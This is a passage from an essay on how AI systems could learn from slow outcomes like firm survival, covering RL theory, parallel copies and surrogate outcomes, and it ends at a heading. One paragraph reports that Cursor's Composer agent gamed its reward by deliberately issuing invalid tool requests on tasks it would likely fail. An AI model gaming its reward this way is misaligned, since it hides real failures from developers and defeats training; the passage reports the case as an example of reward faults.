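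Much of the gain also had little to do with outcomes. Before any training, the model could already do every key step of the sail problem except the last, a cube root. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, with one example or with many, to the model learning to format its answers correctly. When they removed the reward and only encouraged more varied output, the score still rose to 63.4%. A single example seems to bring out abilities the model already had. A system that already partly knew how to run a company might benefit in the same way, but the result is no reason to expect that it could learn something new about business from one firm.

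Agrawal, Tan and colleagues got further by changing what the learner takes from each attempt. Their method, *GEPA* (2025), improves a model's written instructions without changing its network. It runs the system on a few tasks and records what the system did, its scores, and any explanation that comes with them, such as a compiler's error message. A language model uses this record to work out what went wrong and rewrite the instructions. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a larger validation set. Later rewrites start from any version in the pool that is the best so far on at least one problem, because always starting from the best version overall tended to get the search stuck.

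Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, including answering questions from several documents, following instructions and competition mathematics. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task. GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100, and its average score was 54.9 against GRPO's 48.9. On the instruction-following task, GEPA found its best instructions after 678 rollouts. GEPA scored lower than GRPO on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with 32% against 38%. The training runs described above used far more than 24,000 rollouts, so GRPO might have caught up with more training.

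These savings are large enough to matter for slow outcomes. GEPA drew lessons from between 79 and 737 rollouts to reach its best performance, and a developer with 700 finished firms has about that many. However, GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, to find out which version of the instructions was better. Reflection can suggest in an afternoon that a firm failed because it expanded too early, but the developer still needs hundreds of firms to confirm that slower expansion raises survival from 50% to 60%. Agrawal and colleagues propose smaller validation sets as future work, which would save rollouts but lead to more wrong choices.

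The quality of the feedback also matters. A compiler identifies the faulty line, but a bankrupt company's records contain several plausible explanations, and its founder and its bank may favour different ones. GEPA also works in sequence, testing each rewrite before building on it. With three-year episodes, ten successive improvements would take 30 years, even if each improvement needed only a handful of firms.

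One advantage of written lessons is that they are easier to pass on to a new model than changes to a network. This matters when results are slow, because after three years the model that made a firm's first decisions will be obsolete. Instructions that GEPA had developed on a small open model also improved the average score of a different company's model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by nine points. Patel doubts that notes can convey much skill. He compares the idea to a series of saxophone students who each play for the first time after reading the previous student's notes.

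Patel places more hope in a technique called on-policy self-distillation. A model gathers information while working on a long job, and training then changes the network so that the model makes the same predictions without that information as it made with it. This gives feedback on every word instead of one score per episode, and it needs no final outcome. It would be a big change from how models learn on the job today. Patel's example of current practice is Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers and learns from over 400 million requests a day, all of the same kind. Distillation can only preserve what the model has concluded so far, which is a weakness when outcomes take years. If the model decides in a firm's second year that low prices are working, training will build that belief into the network, even if low prices bankrupt the firm in the third.

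### Whether longer episodes require more of them

A three-year episode contains far more decisions than a two-hour one, and all of them share a single result, so a learner would seem to need many more episodes to work out which decisions mattered. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed must grow at least in proportion to some power of the number of decisions in each episode.

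Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, proved them wrong for small problems in which the learner can list every situation and every action. Let S be the number of situations, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, as it does for a firm that either survives or fails. The learner has to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. Leaving out some smaller factors, the proof shows that this takes at most of the order of

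S⁵A⁴(log H)³/ε³

episodes. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log H, so the bound rises about eightfold, while growth in proportion to H would have raised it a hundredfold.

Lengthening the episodes barely raises the number needed here because longer episodes also contain more evidence. Suppose a toy firm is always healthy, short of cash or bankrupt, and chooses between two actions every week. Three years of one firm's history contain up to 156 weekly changes. If a firm once cut its prices while short of cash and recovered the next week, that record can serve as one step in the imagined history of a firm following another plan. The algorithm builds whole histories from recorded steps and uses them to evaluate plans that nobody has tried. It starts new episodes only when it has too few recorded steps to do this. The number of plans worth considering grows quickly with H, but the number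 of episodes needed to evaluate them all grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans.

Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the last dependence on episode length. For a fixed number of situations and actions, their algorithm needs a fixed number of episodes, however long each one is. However, the bound on that number grows exponentially with the number of situations. With ten situations and two actions, it has a factor of around 20¹⁰, or ten trillion, if the unstated constant in the exponent is 1. When the learner may start from any situation and restart whenever it likes, their bound grows only as a power of the number of situations. Resets therefore help a great deal, at least in the bounds proved so far.

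These theorems show that learning from long episodes doesn't inherently require many more episodes than learning from short ones. They don't show that current training avoids this problem. Nobody trains language models by listing every situation, and Taylor and Taylor report that in the methods developers actually use, the random error in each update grows with the length of the rollout. Even the best possible algorithm needs at least on the order of SA/ε² episodes, a result that Wang and colleagues cite from earlier work, so a large number of distinct situations can require many episodes even when a large number of steps does not. A real company is never in exactly the same situation twice, so a practical learner has to treat similar situations as the same, and the theorems don't establish which similarities are safe to rely on. They also assume that an action always has the same chances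 of leading to each result, but those chances drift over the years.

The proofs measure training in episodes, regardless of how long each episode lasts. Li and colleagues explicitly count an episode as a full one even if the learner stops early. By their measure, 385 two-hour tasks and 385 firms run for three years each are the same amount of training. Done one after another, the tasks would take 32 days and the firms 1,155 years.

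## Many copies at once: more episodes, but few rounds and shared luck

The developer has founded 100 firms a year so far, but a company whose AI system serves millions of customers might let the system run a million firms at once. If the results were independent, half a million firms under each of two plans would be enough to detect a difference in survival of about 0.3 percentage points after three years. At 100 firms a year, the developer would need 788 years to detect a difference of one percentage point.

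The copies could also pool what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in numbers called weights. Each copy can compute how its own experience should change the weights, and a central server can average these changes and send the result to every copy. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts this with knowledge that depends on the quirks of one piece of analogue hardware. That knowledge is lost when the hardware fails unless a newer machine has learned to imitate the older one, a process Hinton calls slow and painful. Thousands of identical digital agents can each study different data and share the results efficiently, which Hinton thinks is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

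Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, credits the argument to Hinton and puts numbers on it. A chatbot that learned from a million simultaneous conversations would observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime, since a million hours are 114 years. He expects that by 2030 a single organisation could have at least a million copies learning in parallel at human speed. He estimates that the processors used for training could run about 1.5 million copies afterwards. He also estimates, from demand, that 250 million daily users who each request a few minutes' worth of text would generate about a million person-days of data every day. Either way, the system would gain roughly 2,500 years of experience a day.

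Patel expects learning from deployment to become the main way AI systems improve. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. He says serving users takes 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power but currently does almost nothing to improve the model, even though only deployment shows what mistakes the model makes in real organisations.

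A million firms together accumulate over 2,700 years of operation on their first day, but each is only a day old, and nobody knows which will reach a third anniversary. Steinhardt lists the time needed to collect data from the world among the limits on his imagined workforce. He also describes exchanging k³ copies for one that thinks k² times faster, so 125 copies could become one that is 25 times faster. No similar exchange lets us learn how a firm does in its third year by watching a million firms for one day.

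### Learning from users within hours

Cursor, the company behind the Cursor Tab model that Patel cites, already trains models on the behaviour of its users. For Tab, the feedback is whether the programmer accepts a suggested edit. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

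0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Training changes the weights in the direction

E[ R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that would make that suggestion more likely. The average E has to cover suggestions made by the current model. After each update, the old suggestions come from a different policy, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to get fresh ones, which takes one and a half to two hours. At Tab's daily volume, each round yields at least 25 million requests. More users would make the average more precise, but Cursor would still have to wait for the next deployment. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

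Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) reports that each round takes about five hours. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from user interactions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for unexpected faults and deploys it. At that pace, Cursor could complete more than 5,000 rounds in the three years that one generation of firms needs for its first round.

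Jackson and colleagues used some of those rounds to correct two faults in the reward. Composer sometimes has to use tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool requests. The model learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Such faults do little harm when the next version is five hours away. If a million firms shared a policy with a similar fault, all of them might follow it for three years before the results exposed the fault.

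Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result. They are adapting their training to agents that return to the user every few hours or less, still a very short delay compared with the life of a company.

Other proposals use even faster signals. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from the user's next message. It compares the model's original answer with the one it would have given after seeing that message, and trains the model towards the second. Training on real conversations this way improved the model's scores on standard instruction-following tests. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) addresses two practical obstacles. Real environments usually return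 text instead of a numerical score, and the developer's servers typically cannot access the place where the user runs the model. Its method extracts lessons from records of the model's work, trains them into the weights and deploys the improved model to collect better records. The cycle then repeats, so this too is learning in rounds.

These examples make pooled learning from deployment credible, but they all rely on fast feedback. Patel adds that the online-learning systems shipped so far have had to learn the same thing across millions of users. He knows of none that learns different things for different users, although every company is different and much of what a new employee has to learn applies only at that company. A shared model could therefore learn general cash management from a million firms much more easily than it could learn to manage one particular factory.

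### Learning in batches

How many three-year rounds would a million firms need? Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, study this question for a learner that divides K episodes into batches before it starts. It chooses one policy for each batch and follows it until the batch ends. The episodes within a batch can all run at the same time, as in a medical trial that treats one group of patients before the doctors design the next phase. The learner's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not using the best policy from the beginning:

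Regret(K) = Σ (V* − Vₖ)

V* is the expected reward of the best policy, and Vₖ is the expected reward of the policy used in episode k. A good learner's regret over K episodes is roughly proportional to √K, so its average regret per episode shrinks as K grows.

If the learner only has to choose among a few fixed plans, it needs very few batches. With a million episodes, a good schedule has batches of about 1,000, 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 episodes, followed by a last batch with the rest. A bad choice in the first batch can lose at most 1,000 firms. After n episodes, the learner can rule out any plan that is worse than the best by much more than 1/√n. A wrong choice in the second batch therefore loses about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, firms per episode, which comes to about 1,000 firms over 32,000 episodes. The later batches lose about the same number. In general, if there are K episodes in total,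 batch m contains K^(1 − 1/2^m) of them, and about log₂ log₂ K batches are enough. That is between four and five for a million episodes and between five and six for a trillion.

Five batches of three years each would take 15 years, but the developer needs them only if she wants to keep losses low while she learns. If she is willing to put half her firms on the worse plan, she can compare two fixed plans in a single round, as she did with 385 firms per plan.

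Problems with many steps are harder because a learner has to get the early steps right before it can learn anything about the later ones. One example is a lock with 30 dials, each with ten digits, that must be set in order. A wrong digit jams the lock for good, and the learner sees which dial jammed it. The proof by Zhang and colleagues uses chains like this, in which the right action at each step keeps the agent on the path to the reward and any other action takes it off for the rest of the episode.

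A learner that makes one attempt at a time rules out one digit with every failure. It can fail at most nine times per dial, or 270 times in all, so it opens the lock by the 271st attempt. If every attempt took three years, opening the lock could take 813 years.

Now suppose a million copies try at once. The first six dials have a million possible settings, so each copy can try a different one, and one of them will get past the sixth dial. That copy has only a one in ten chance of guessing the seventh digit, so the round reveals little more than the first six. In the next round, all the copies enter those six digits and try every setting of the next six dials. The learner needs five rounds for 30 dials, or 15 years. That is far less than 813 years, but adding even more copies saves relatively little time. A trillion copies would cover 12 dials per round and still need three rounds, or nine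 years. Opening the lock in the first round would take 10³⁰ copies.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of the same form. For H steps and A possible actions, any learner that keeps regret proportional to √K, apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem, needs a number of batches of at least the order of

H / log_A(K) + log₂ log₂ K

log_A(K) is the number of dials that K attempts can cover, which is six for a million attempts and ten digits. Ignoring constants, the first term is then 30/6 = 5. Squaring K halves this term and adds one to the second. With the constants used in the proof, however, the theorem rules nothing out for a lock this short, so the figure of five rounds comes from the arithmetic of the lock. The theorem shows that the same pattern holds for long problems in general.

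The paper also gives an algorithm that needs only on the order of H + log₂ log₂ K batches. It explores one step at a time, going through all H steps twice, and then eliminates the remaining bad policies in a few large batches. For 30 steps, the exploration alone takes 60 batches, or 180 years at three years each, and the algorithm's guarantee holds only with vastly more than a million episodes.

### When a learner can start in the middle

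The lock requires several rounds because nobody can reach the seventh dial without passing the first six. If the learner could start at any dial, it could test all ten digits on all 30 dials with 300 attempts in a single round. The developer could do something similar by buying firms of different ages. If it bought a firm on its second anniversary, it would learn after one year how the system handles a third year. But the previous owners would have shaped that firm, so it might have different problems from the firms the system had run from the start.

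Even with this freedom, one round isn't always enough. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) studies a learner that can ask about any action in any situation. It receives the exact reward and the exact probabilities of what happens next, as though it had tried the action infinitely often. The learner asks its questions in batches, and each batch can depend only on the answers to earlier ones. In this framework, one batch is enough if the number of situations or the length of episodes is limited.

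The harder problems go on indefinitely and have too many situations to list. The learner knows that the value of an action is a weighted sum of d known features, but it doesn't know the weights. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows only as a power of d, the learner may need at least on the order of log log d batches. Two batches are therefore not always enough. Earlier work had left this open, because its examples of problems that one batch couldn't solve needed only two. The proof holds even when the answers involve no luck, so running more copies of the same experiment would not help.

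As a number of years, log log d is a weak limit, since log₂ log₂ d is only 4.3 even for a million features and the proof doesn't specify the constant. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to an episode that ends when the developer checks a firm after exactly three years, because that episode has a limited length. The theorem is closer to the case of a company that should still be doing well in the distant future.

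### Why the worst case may not apply

These lower bounds describe the worst case. Mistakes do less harm in a company than on the lock, since managers can reverse many of them, and a system that already knows something about business won't guess at random. If its knowledge left only two plausible digits on each dial instead of ten, a million copies could cover almost 20 dials in a round, and opening the lock would take two rounds, or six years.

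The bounds also assume that each policy stays the same until its batch is over. Suppose instead that the developer can update every running firm, that each dial takes about five weeks, and that a wrong choice makes a firm fail visibly at once. She could then start five groups of a million firms each, five weeks apart. The first group finds the first six digits. The second group, one dial behind, gets each of these digits from the first just in time, so it reaches the seventh dial with all its firms intact and can find the next six. The remaining groups do the same, and the lock opens after 3.4 years instead of 15. This works only because failures are visible early, whereas a bad decision in a real company may look harmless for years.

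The model also excludes agents that learn during an episode. In the theorems, a policy chooses each action using only the current situation and the current step of the episode. A language model running a firm can also use its memory of what happened last month, so its behaviour can change even though its weights don't. If it notices a mistake in time, it can correct it without waiting for the next round, but the next generation of firms still can't benefit from the final result until it arrives.

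### A million firms in the same economy

The lock involves no luck, so one successful copy is enough to reveal a digit. But firms succeed or fail partly for reasons unrelated to their decisions. Firms that operate at the same time share some of those reasons, such as a recession or a rise in interest rates, so their results are correlated. The *effective sample size* of correlated results is the number of independent results that would provide as much information.

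Suppose that n firms run in the same period, that each result has variance σ², and that any two results have correlation ρ. The variance of the average result is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.05, a million firms count as 20 independent ones. The table shows how quickly the benefit of adding firms shrinks.

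| Firms in one period | Effective number if ρ = 0.001 | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | Effective number if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 99 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 20 |

These correlations are only examples, but 0.05 isn't extreme. If half of all firms survive on average, a correlation of 0.05 means the survival rate typically varies by about 11 percentage points from one period to another. With a million firms, the developer could measure the survival rate of their period almost perfectly but would learn little about whether that period was a good one, and so couldn't tell how many firms the same policy would keep alive in another.

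### Comparing plans within a period

If the developer only wants to know which plan is better, and not the survival rate in an average period, she can assign the plans at random to firms that start at the same time. A recession that lowers survival by 15 points under both plans leaves the difference between them unchanged, so for this comparison a million firms can again give nearly as much information as a million independent results.

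Software companies routinely do this in A/B tests. In one such test of Composer, Jackson and colleagues found that the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. A public holiday or internet outage during the test should have affected both groups of users alike. Reinforcement learning can likewise score each firm against others founded in the same year, much as the developer earlier scored firms against others in the same town.

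The common shock is therefore a weaker objection to parallel copies than it appears from the table. A problem remains if the difference between the plans depends on the period. For example, a plan that relies on heavy borrowing may beat a cautious plan while interest rates are low and lose to it when they rise. If the developer founds a million firms at the start of a long period of cheap credit, the comparison will clearly favour borrowing, and she may then use that plan in a period when it fails.

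The size of this problem depends on how much the effect varies. Let τ² be the variance of the true difference between the plans from one period to another. The developer spreads n firms equally over P periods and gives half of the firms in each period to each plan. Within one period, each plan has n/(2P) firms. The average result of each plan has a variance of 2Pσ²/n due to the luck of individual firms, so their difference has a variance of 4Pσ²/n. The true difference in that period adds τ². Averaging over P independent periods divides the sum by P:

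variance of the estimated difference = τ²/P + 4σ²/n

Adding firms reduces only the second term. Suppose borrowing improves survival by ten percentage points on average, but this advantage varies between periods with a standard deviation of ten points. With 10,000 firms in a single period, the standard error of the estimated average advantage would be 10.05 points. With a million firms, it would be 10.00. To detect the average advantage at the same significance level and power as before, the developer needs about eight periods, however many firms she runs in each.

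If she waits for each generation of firms to finish before founding the next, eight periods take 24 years. But she doesn't need the results of one generation to start the next, because she is comparing the same two plans every time. She could found a new generation every year and have all eight results after ten years. Economic conditions often last for several years, so these eight generations would probably contain less information than eight independent periods. To get as much information as eight independent periods would give her, she would probably need between 10 and 24 years.

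She can also spread the firms across countries. Eight countries whose economies move independently would provide as much information in one period as one country does in eight periods, as long as the effect varies as much between countries as it does over time. But a pandemic or a worldwide rise in interest rates affects many countries at once, so the gain will usually be smaller.

For some decisions, τ may be close to zero. Keeping accurate accounts probably helps in every period, and the learner could establish that in one round with a million firms. For decisions about borrowing, the learner could try to record the conditions in which each plan works, such as the level of interest rates, rather than only average over them. To do this from its own episodes, it must have seen firms under both high and low rates, so founding more firms while rates are low does not help.

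### Copies that compete with each other

Random assignment has another weakness when the firms affect one another. Suppose a town has enough customers for only 50 of its 100 firms to survive. Half the firms advertise aggressively, and the other half don't advertise. The advertisers take customers from the others, so 60% of the advertisers survive and only 40% of the others do, an advantage of 20 percentage points. If all 100 firms advertise this way, the town still has customers for only 50 of them, so 50% survive, the same as if nobody advertised.

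Statisticians call it *interference* when one firm's result depends on the plan given to another. More copies do not correct the error, so if the developer repeated the experiment in 10,000 similar towns, she would only get a more precise estimate of the same misleading 20 points. That estimate would still be useful for running a single firm among competitors who don't advertise, but not for predicting what happens when a million firms all use the same policy.

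Copies of one AI system are particularly likely to interfere with each other, because they tend to make the same choices. If a million copies identify the same neglected market, they will all enter it and make it crowded. If a million copies trade on the same signal, they will move the price against themselves. If the firms supply one another, one bankruptcy can also cause others, which raises the correlation ρ between their results. A million new firms would probably also affect wages and rents, so the experiment would change the economy it was supposed to measure.

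The usual remedy is to assign plans to whole markets. The developer could have every firm advertise in half of the towns and no firm advertise in the other half. In the example, she would then correctly find that both groups of towns have a survival rate of 50%. But she would be comparing towns instead of firms, so if her million firms were spread over 1,000 towns, she would have only 1,000 units to compare, and fewer if customers could easily shop in the next town.

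When copies of the same system compete against each other, their success rate may not measure how good their advice is. If they advise both candidates in every election, exactly half of the candidates they advise win, whether the advice is brilliant or useless. The developer could still learn which of two versions wins more often against the other, but not how well either would do against a human adviser. Outcomes that affect a whole nation also provide few separate cases to learn from. A million copies could each propose a different tax reform, but there are only about 200 countries in which to try one.

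## Learning before the outcome arrives: value estimates and surrogate outcomes

Some evidence about a firm, such as its cash balance, its list of customers or a lawsuit, arrives long before its three-year result. If a learner can estimate the final outcome well from this evidence, it can correct its policy without waiting for it, and a round might take six months instead of three years.

### Updating one estimate from the next

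A *value function*, V, is a learned estimate of the eventual outcome, made from the present situation. If V(s) = 0.5, the learner gives a firm in situation s a 50% chance of reaching its third anniversary. *Temporal-difference learning* revises these estimates after every step, using the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way, γ is the discount on later rewards, and α is a small number that sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the difference between the learner's current prediction and its prediction one step ago.

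Suppose a new firm starts with V(s) = 0.50. Six months later it has signed a large customer, and the learner's estimate for firms in that position is V(s′) = 0.70. No reward has arrived yet, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the update is

0.50 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52

The learner's value estimate for firms that start this way is now slightly higher, two and a half years before this firm's result arrives. The learner can also use the bracketed term, +0.20, to score the decisions made in those six months. The critic that Taylor and Taylor recommend can give feedback on part of an episode in this way.

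The update depends on already having an estimate such as the 0.70. If every estimate starts at zero, the bracket is 0 + 0 − 0 at each step, and the learner learns nothing until the first firm reaches its third anniversary. That result changes only the estimate for firms aged two and a half. A second pass through the firm's record also changes the estimate for two-year-old firms, and with six half-yearly steps, it takes six passes in total to change the estimate for the founding day. Once the record exists, these passes take very little computing time.

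Observing firms of different ages at the same time can shorten the wait further. Demographers calculate life expectancy from this year's death rates at every age, so they don't have to wait for a generation to die. A developer who owns firms at every stage could likewise introduce a new plan in all of them and watch for six months. If 90% of the firms at each stage survive the half-year, she can estimate three-year survival as 0.9⁶, or 53%.

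This calculation assumes that a firm's recorded situation includes everything about its past that affects its future. That would be false if the new plan slowly made suppliers less patient without this showing in the records. A value estimate is also specific to a policy. The 0.70 is based on how firms with a large customer did under whoever ran them before, and a system that neglects large customers would do worse.

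Mistakes in V feed back into training. If firms with more cash have usually survived, a system may learn to take out expensive loans, because each loan raises the cash balance and therefore the estimate. Training will keep rewarding borrowing until the loans fall due.

### Market prices and other ready-made estimates

Paul Christiano has said that market prices serve as a strong value function in day trading. A share's price combines the beliefs of many buyers and sellers about a company's profits, including profits ten years away. A trader who buys at 100 and sees a price of 103 an hour later can count the gain without waiting for any of those profits. The market supplies the value estimates at both times, V(s) and V(s′), so the trader's system doesn't have to learn them.

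The other items on Patel's list of hard-to-train skills have worse early estimates of the outcome. An election campaign has polls and betting odds, which can move within days of a speech. A lawsuit has settlement offers, but these partly reflect how badly each side wants to avoid a trial. A new private company gets a valuation when it raises money, which may happen only every year or two and involve a handful of investors. A city's ten-year housing policy has hardly anything comparable.

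Prices are also a better early signal for a small trader than for a manager, because the trader can't change the company. A manager can cut maintenance to report higher profits, which may raise the share price until the machines break down. Where no trustworthy price exists, the developer has to build an estimate from old data and find out how far she can rely on it.

### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers have long used *surrogate outcomes*, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome they are believed to predict. For example, cancer trials use tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; in draft since at least 2019) describes how to combine several such measurements.

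The method needs two sets of data. The old data contain the early measurements S and the long-run outcome Y, along with background facts X known at the start. The new data come from an experiment that compares two plans, but only S and X are available so far. The analyst first uses the old data to fit the index

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

which is the average long-run outcome of cases with those early measurements and that background. She then calculates the index for every case in the new experiment and compares the averages under the two plans. The difference is her estimate of the long-run effect.

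The index is similar to the value function because both predict the final outcome from the present situation. Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction toward later ones, while the analyst fits the index directly to final outcomes that have already been observed.

If she assigns the plans at random, the method rests on two further assumptions:

- *Surrogacy*: the plan affects the long-run outcome only through the measured signals. Once she knows S and X, knowing which plan a firm followed tells her nothing more about Y.
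- *Comparability*: the old relation still holds, so cases with the same S and X have the same expected outcome in the new setting as in the old data. Drift can break this assumption.

Suppose that in the old data, every extra $1,000 of first-year sales was associated with $500 more profit over three years. A new plan uses pushy sales tactics and raises first-year sales by $10,000, so the index predicts $5,000 more profit. But the tactics also make customers trust the firm less, which nobody measured, and the lost repeat business reduces profit by $8,000. The plan's true effect is therefore 5,000 − 8,000 = −$3,000. A developer relying on the index would choose a plan that loses money, and a larger experiment would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

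That was a failure of surrogacy, but comparability can also fail, even if no signal is missing. If sales rose in the old data because products improved but now rise because of discounts, each extra $1,000 of sales might bring $100 of profit instead of $500.

Adding more signals to an index can make its predictions more accurate. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on advertisements. It works when the advertisements are informative but fails for clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Those people soon leave the seller's website, so adding the time people spend there reduces the error. The developer could also add complaints and refunds to her index, provided that the old records contain them and that some of the old firms had angered their customers.

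### Nine years of job training in six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. Researchers had assigned people to the programme at random and followed them for nine years (36 quarters). In Riverside, where 4,405 people took part and 1,040 served as the control group, the programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

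Athey and colleagues tested whether early data could have revealed this figure. They set aside Riverside's long-run results and fitted the index to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme. The early signals were quarterly employment, earnings and welfare receipt. For comparison, they calculated a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

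| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The naive estimate is far too high after six quarters because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index corrects for this by using the old data on how much early employment usually lasts. With six quarters of data, it comes within 0.3 points of the true effect, seven and a half years before that effect can be measured directly.

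The result is impressive, but Athey and colleagues could choose six quarters only because they already knew the long-run effect. With one quarter, the index would have missed most of it. Their test of surrogacy checks whether the programme still predicts long-run employment once the early signals are known, which also requires the long-run results. They propose that researchers build a library of which signals have been sufficient for which kinds of programme, so that later studies could rely on it.

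The old data were also unusually suitable, since they came from the same programme, in the same state, over the same nine years. An analyst six quarters into the Riverside trial would not have had them, because the other counties' nine years weren't over either. She would have needed records from an earlier programme, run when the labour market may have been different.

Even with these data, a test rejected the comparability assumption. People in Riverside later had employment rates about one percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same background and the same record over the first six quarters. A gap that is equal for everyone cancels out when the analyst compares the two groups, which may be why the estimate was still good.

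Without assuming both surrogacy and comparability, we cannot tell from the early data whether the programme helped or harmed people. Athey and colleagues calculated that if surrogacy might fail, six quarters of data were compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points. If only comparability might fail, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points.

A later analysis of the same trials, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), found that the fitting method matters when there are many signals. An index fitted by ridge regression, which keeps the weight on each signal small, came closer to the truth as the analysts added more kinds of measurement, but one fitted by ordinary regression did not. The ridge index also improved when they extended the early data from 16 quarters to 32, though 32 quarters is eight of the nine years.

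*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) repeated the exercise on nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, whichever version of the method they used. They suggest this happened because some relevant signals were missing and the predictive model was biased. The underestimate may be smaller for simple interventions. They could not tell whether it grows with the time between the signals and the outcome, which is the question that matters most for outcomes that take years.

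Bernard and colleagues also found that estimates from the index had standard errors 52% as large as those from the actual long-run results. The index predicts an average outcome from the early signals, so it leaves out later luck, such as a rival's bankruptcy in a firm's third year. If the same reduction held for firms, the developer could compare two plans with about 104 firms each (0.52² × 385) instead of 385. Early signals can therefore ease the shortage of episodes as well as the shortage of rounds. But the smaller standard errors reflect only less chance variation, and a missing signal would bias the comparison as much with 104 firms per plan as with 385.

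### Two weeks for two months at Netflix

Online companies have tested early signals on far more experiments than economists can. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 A/B tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, which compared 1,098 alternative versions with the existing one. The long-run outcome was a user's average daily behaviour over 63 days, which the surrogate index predicted from the same behaviour in the first 14. They fitted the index either to the same users' records from before the test or to data from another test in the same part of the product.

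Decisions based on the index agreed with decisions based on the full 63 days about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that always said "no effect" would have agreed 79% of the time, the share of 63-day results that showed no significant effect. The paper also reports that 86.5% of the index's results were not significant. Since the two shares differ by 7.5 points, the methods can agree in at most 92.5% of cases, so the 95% figure is probably a little too high.

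For Netflix's launch decisions, the more useful figures are that 79% of the versions the index favoured also had a significantly positive effect after 63 days, and that the index favoured 65% of all versions with such an effect. It never favoured a version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed ideas, while switching from two-month to two-week tests could quadruple the number it can run. This assumes that the company has enough good ideas left to test and that extra tests cost little. Extra tests would be expensive for a developer who has to found real firms for each one.

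The experiment is also easier than the company problem because the first 14 days are part of the 63-day average. A firm's first eight months are the same fraction of three years, but the outcome, whether the firm still exists, is measured only at the end.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change rarely have opposite signs. But when Facebook switched off some of the quality filters in its ranking system for a random group of users, they were more active than other users by most measures after a month, and less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but above that of a comparison group after three months.

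Both changes affected the quality of content, much as the pushy sales tactics affected trust. Workshop participants said reversals are more common with changes to quality, pricing and aggressive charging in games. A system that runs companies would make decisions about all of these. The participants also admitted that systematic evidence is scarce, because platforms seldom run long experiments and tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large.

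### Podcasts that listeners return to

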